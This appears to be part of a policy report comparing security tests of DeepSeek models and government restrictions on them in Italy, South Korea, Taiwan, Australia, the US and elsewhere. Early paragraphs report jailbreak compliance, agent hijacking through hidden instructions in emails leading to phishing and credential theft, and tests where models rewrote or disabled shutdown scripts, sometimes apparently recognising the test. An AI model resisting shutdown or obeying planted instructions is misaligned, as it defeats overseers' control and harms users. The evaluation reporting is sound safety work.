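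In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It ran the downloaded weights rather than DeepSeek's API, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

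The result on agent hijacking is probably the most important for a government office. An agent is a model that can act, for instance by reading and sending email. An attacker hijacks it by hiding instructions in a message or document, which the agent then follows instead of its user's. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

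CAISI is not a neutral party. Its task is to study "adversary" AI, and the US commerce secretary used the results to declare that "American AI dominates". But the gaps are large, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) distinguishes between weaker and stronger Chinese models. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 and other downloaded models on its own servers, in a mock office with email, a calendar and documents. It tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and new ones tailored to each model. None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2, which is made by the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably more resistant than the other open-weight models it tested, including DeepSeek's. The closed American models resisted the tailored attacks even better.

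CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested whether irrelevant details about the customer affected the security of code written by the full R1 model. It used 50 coding tasks and sent 30,250 prompts in all. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt included no such details, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the answer.

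The exact percentages are uncertain because another language model graded the code, and its verdict on whether code was vulnerable matched a human expert's in 91% of the 85 answers checked. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write unsafe code. It thought political training had more likely taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that this also affected its coding. None of the triggers concerned the Czech Republic, so the 19% figure is more useful for most Czech offices, and it is a good reason to check the code.

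The newest tests suggest that DeepSeek's models are improving. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found the August 2026 version of V4 Pro substantially safer than the April one. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia ran and interpreted the tests itself. Safety still depended heavily on guardrails, which are additional safeguards around the model. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. It often seemed to recognise this kind of test, so these figures may not reflect its ordinary behaviour. Concordia also tested the model through an API instead of downloading the weights. An office that downloaded and ran the model itself would have to supply its own guardrails.

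Another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, found a similar pattern in the smaller V4.1 Flash. The model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

In a joint report with the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warned that Chinese models may differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". This warning is hard to disprove. CrowdStrike's result is a small example of such a difference, because an ordinary coding test would not mention Tibet. The committees also noted that other companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model, so an office may not know it is running one of DeepSeek's.

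The exemption therefore deals with the risk of sending data to DeepSeek, but it is not a general safety approval. A ministry that uses a local model only for translation mainly risks slanted or poor translations. If the ministry lets the model read incoming email and send replies, an attacker who hijacks this agent could make it forward documents to them without contacting DeepSeek. The ministry would need to restrict what the agent can open and send, which the exemption does not require.

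## What other governments did

The ten countries and territories on NÚKIB's list took measures that varied greatly in strength. An Italian order covered everyone in the country, while an Indian ministry only advised its own staff. In 2026 the United States went further than the Czech government by telling its civilian agencies to remove even products that other companies had developed using DeepSeek.

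### Data-protection orders

A data-protection authority can act on behalf of everyone whose personal data a company handles. In the European Union (EU), these authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante found that the app was gone but people in Italy could still use the website. On 30 January it ordered the company to stop processing their data immediately, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025).

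Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, based its order against DeepSeek on Article 58(2)(f) of GDPR, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. The Garante objected that DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal ground for each use of the data. The company also had no representative in the EU and had not properly answered the authority's questions. The Garante treated the storage of data in China as a breach of GDPR's security rules.

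The order supports NÚKIB's point about where the data goes. It does not mention espionage or Chinese intelligence law, so it does not support NÚKIB's prediction about what China will do with the data. DeepSeek could have fixed most of the faults fairly easily by translating the policy, appointing a representative and answering the questions, but moving the data out of China would have been harder.

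Ignoring the order can lead to fines and a criminal penalty, but the Garante had no simple way to block the website. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the Garante wrote to an association of internet providers to point out the breach. It could not demand a block, because Italian law lets authorities order one for pirated football or illegal betting but not for a breach of privacy law. The providers said they were open to dialogue but did not block the site. The Garante then looked to parliament for a new law, and to the communications authority, AGCom, for help under the EU's Digital Services Act.

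In a second Italian case, the competition authority, AGCM, investigated whether DeepSeek gave users enough warning that its chatbot can invent facts. It closed the case on 16 December 2025 without finding an infringement, after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings, including Italian ones on the chat and sign-up pages. DeepSeek also agreed to show Italian terms of use by default to visitors with Italian IP addresses (AGCM 2025). AGCM called this the site's first national customisation. It accepted these commitments even though the Garante had told DeepSeek eleven months earlier to stop processing Italians' data.

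In that case, AGCom and AGCM also disagreed over whether the Digital Services Act covers DeepSeek, which could affect any future block. AGCom argued that it does because DeepSeek works like a search engine. AGCM replied that the search function is optional and that the chatbot mostly answers from what it learned in training. If AGCM is right, the Garante may get less help from the Act than it hoped. The Garante's own order has no end date, and the Garante does not appear to have lifted it by late 2026.

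DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission. The company admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, named a local representative and, on the commission's recommendation, suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed available.

The commission reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. The app had also sent the text that users typed into it to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used the firm's cloud service to improve security and the app, and that it had stopped sending the typed text on 10 April. The commission told DeepSeek to delete the text it had already sent.

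This finding is the best public evidence for NÚKIB's claim about ByteDance, because NowSecure had traced only device data to ByteDance's cloud platform. It does not show that the Chinese state read the data.

Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy for Korean users. The company could still transfer data out of Korea, but it had to explain the transfers and have a legal basis for them. South Korea's defence, foreign and trade ministries had separately blocked DeepSeek on work computers in February. A better privacy policy gives a ministry worried about Chinese intelligence little reason to lift such a block.

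In May 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German app stores, stop sending data to China or meet the legal conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did not comply, and on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to review such reports.

Kamp relied on GDPR's rules about transfers outside the EU, which require protection close to the European standard. Kamp said DeepSeek had not shown that users' data had such protection in China. An order or a fine would have been hard to enforce against a company with no office in the EU. A report under Article 16 is not an order, so Apple and Google could decide for themselves whether the app was illegal. Neither appears to have removed it from the German stores. Even if they had, the website would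 have remained available, as it did in Italy.

### Bans on government use

Banning a service from government devices is much easier than banning it nationwide, because it requires no cooperation from the company. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs banned DeepSeek from government devices on 31 January 2025, and Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed the ban a few days later. The ban was based on 2019 rules against products that endanger national cybersecurity, and the ministry cited the risk of data leaking to China.

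Taiwan's ban covers central and local authorities, public schools, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure. A Taiwanese power company therefore may not use DeepSeek, whereas a Czech one can decide how to respond.

On 4 February 2025, the secretary of Australia's Home Affairs Department, Stephanie Foster, banned DeepSeek in a direction under the Protective Security Policy Framework, the security rules for federal bodies. The department judged that DeepSeek posed an unacceptable security risk to the government. Federal bodies had to find and remove its products, applications and web services, block them on government systems and devices, and report when they had finished. The word "products" seems to include downloaded models, though the reasons for the ban fit the hosted services better. The direction does not apply to private users. Neither Australia nor Taiwan appears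 to have withdrawn its ban by late 2026.

In the United States, several state governors acted before the federal government did. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas was first, banning DeepSeek and several other Chinese apps from state-issued devices on 31 January 2025. New York followed on 10 February, when Governor Kathy Hochul banned DeepSeek from state-managed devices and networks, citing surveillance and censorship.

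Virginia's Executive Order 46 came a day later and is more detailed. It bans DeepSeek on state-owned or leased devices and on state networks, partly because studies found unencrypted traffic and weak safeguards against harmful requests, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*. The order applies to executive branch agencies and their staff, and to contractors when they use state equipment. It also bars "any person" from using DeepSeek over the state's wireless networks, which would include visitors to state offices, as Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) noted. In Georgia and Kansas, legislators proposed bans that also covered other Chinese models.

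Some of the other measures on NÚKIB's list are weaker. The Dutch government told civil servants not to use the app on work devices, under an existing policy on apps from countries that run hacking campaigns against the Netherlands. The Dutch data-protection authority also advised the public to be careful. In Canada, the federal IT agency restricted the chatbot on the mobile devices it manages, and the government's chief information officer recommended that other departments do the same.

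India is a marginal example of a government restricting DeepSeek. In January 2025, its finance ministry advised staff to avoid AI tools on office devices because of the risk to confidential documents, naming both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The same week, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said India would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers. This resembles the Czech exemption for local deployment and suggests that the Indian government objected to sending data abroad rather than to the models themselves.

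Denmark and Norway don't seem to have announced national bans comparable to Taiwan's or Australia's, so their presence on the list is weak evidence of what their officials may use. By April 2025, far fewer than ten governments had banned DeepSeek across their whole administration.

### The American procurement order

The US federal government first set rules on DeepSeek department by department. By March 2025, bureaus of the Commerce Department had told staff not to download or view DeepSeek on government equipment, according to Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*.

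Congress then dealt with defence and intelligence in the defence authorisation act of December 2025. Section 1532 requires the Pentagon to remove any AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer and bars its contractors from using such AI on Pentagon contracts. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, also covers AI from any company in which High-Flyer holds at least 20%. This threshold is a clearer test than the undefined "affiliates" in the Czech measures. The Pentagon can waive the ban for research, security testing, some military operations and mission-critical work.

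Section 6604 is narrower and concerns the DeepSeek application and any successor on the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. It probably doesn't cover a downloaded model on an isolated machine, since it refers to an "application or service" rather than all of DeepSeek's AI.

Most civilian agencies had no common rule until the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, dated 24 July 2026. The public learned of it only in October, when DHS published notice 2026-21447 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

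The legal basis for the order is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under the act, a council of federal officials studies whether a supplier is a security risk and recommends what to do. DHS can then issue an order for civilian agencies, and the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence can do so for their own agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). The first such order, in 2025, was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, so the act can also be used against firms that aren't Chinese.

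Order 2026-01 requires agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and to either remove DeepSeek's products from their IT systems or seek an exception. The removal requirement also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). The order does not apply to the agencies' national security systems.

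The wording on third-party products goes well beyond the Czech resolution. Suppose an American company runs a downloaded DeepSeek model in its own data centre and sells a federal agency a search tool based on it. The agency would have to remove the tool even though no text reaches China. Under the Czech resolution, the same tool would be neither clearly a service "provided by" DeepSeek nor clearly a local deployment.

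The scope of "developed using" is less clear. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) described the ban as covering any technology built with the aid of DeepSeek's models. On that reading, an ordinary accounting program could be banned because a programmer had asked DeepSeek to write part of it, and the agency could not reliably detect this by inspecting the program. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) also noted that third-party products are difficult to track.

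US agencies will have to rely heavily on their suppliers. According to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, federal contract rules already require contractors to check SAM.gov for orders issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), and forbid them to provide or use anything those orders prohibit when carrying out a contract. This is the main advantage over the Czech approach, where each ministry has to write its own disclosure duty into a contract. The American rules still let a company use DeepSeek for its other customers and do not affect private individuals.

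Most of DHS's reasons are the same as NÚKIB's, and they do not explain why an agency should remove a downloaded model. The only reason DHS gives for that is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The tests by CAISI and CrowdStrike would have given DHS a better argument.

An agency can ask for an exception if removing the product would harm mission-critical work or if there is a national interest in keeping it. The agency has to suggest other safeguards where it can, and the cybersecurity agency CISA decides. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to apply. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the notice was published on 20 October. Agencies may well have received the order in July, but a supplier that first read about it in October would have been too late to ask its customer to apply. If the 60 days began with publication,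 the deadline would be 19 December 2026.

China objected on the day the notice appeared in the Federal Register. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused the United States of "overstretching" national security and politicising technology and trade (ABC News, *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and said China would take "all necessary measures" against actions that caused it substantive harm, but did not specify any (Zhang, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026).

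Neither quoted reply addresses the American claim that Chinese authorities can access DeepSeek's data. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst cited in Zhang's article, made the more practical objection that agencies and contractors would have to pay more for other AI tools. That is plausible, since DeepSeek's models are cheap. Ma also expected little effect on the use of Chinese models elsewhere, because anyone can still download them.

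DeepSeek has no obvious way to get the order lifted by improving its products. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) noted that the Acronis order was indefinite. A supplier has only limited recourse once an order is issued. DeepSeek could repair its app and rewrite its privacy policy, as it did for South Korea, but it would still be based in China and subject to Chinese law.

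### The measures compared

The table describes the measures as issued. In the last column, "complies" means that DeepSeek fixes the faults the authority named.

| Measure | Who is protected | Is the public affected? | Is local deployment allowed? | Can it be lifted if DeepSeek complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech resolution, July 2025 | State offices | No | Yes, under conditions | No set procedure; the cabinet would have to repeal it |
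| Italian order, January 2025 | People in Italy | Yes, though the website stayed reachable | Yes, if DeepSeek receives no personal data | Probably, but storage in China is a major obstacle |
| South Korean suspension, February 2025 | App users in South Korea | Yes, but only new downloads | Yes | Yes; downloads resumed in April 2025 |
| Taiwanese ban, January 2025 | Public bodies and critical infrastructure | No | No clear exemption | No set procedure |
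| Australian direction, February 2025 | Federal bodies | No | Probably not | No set procedure |
| US Order 2026-01, July 2026 | Federal civilian agencies | No, apart from suppliers | No, unless CISA grants an exception | Unlikely while DeepSeek is based in China |
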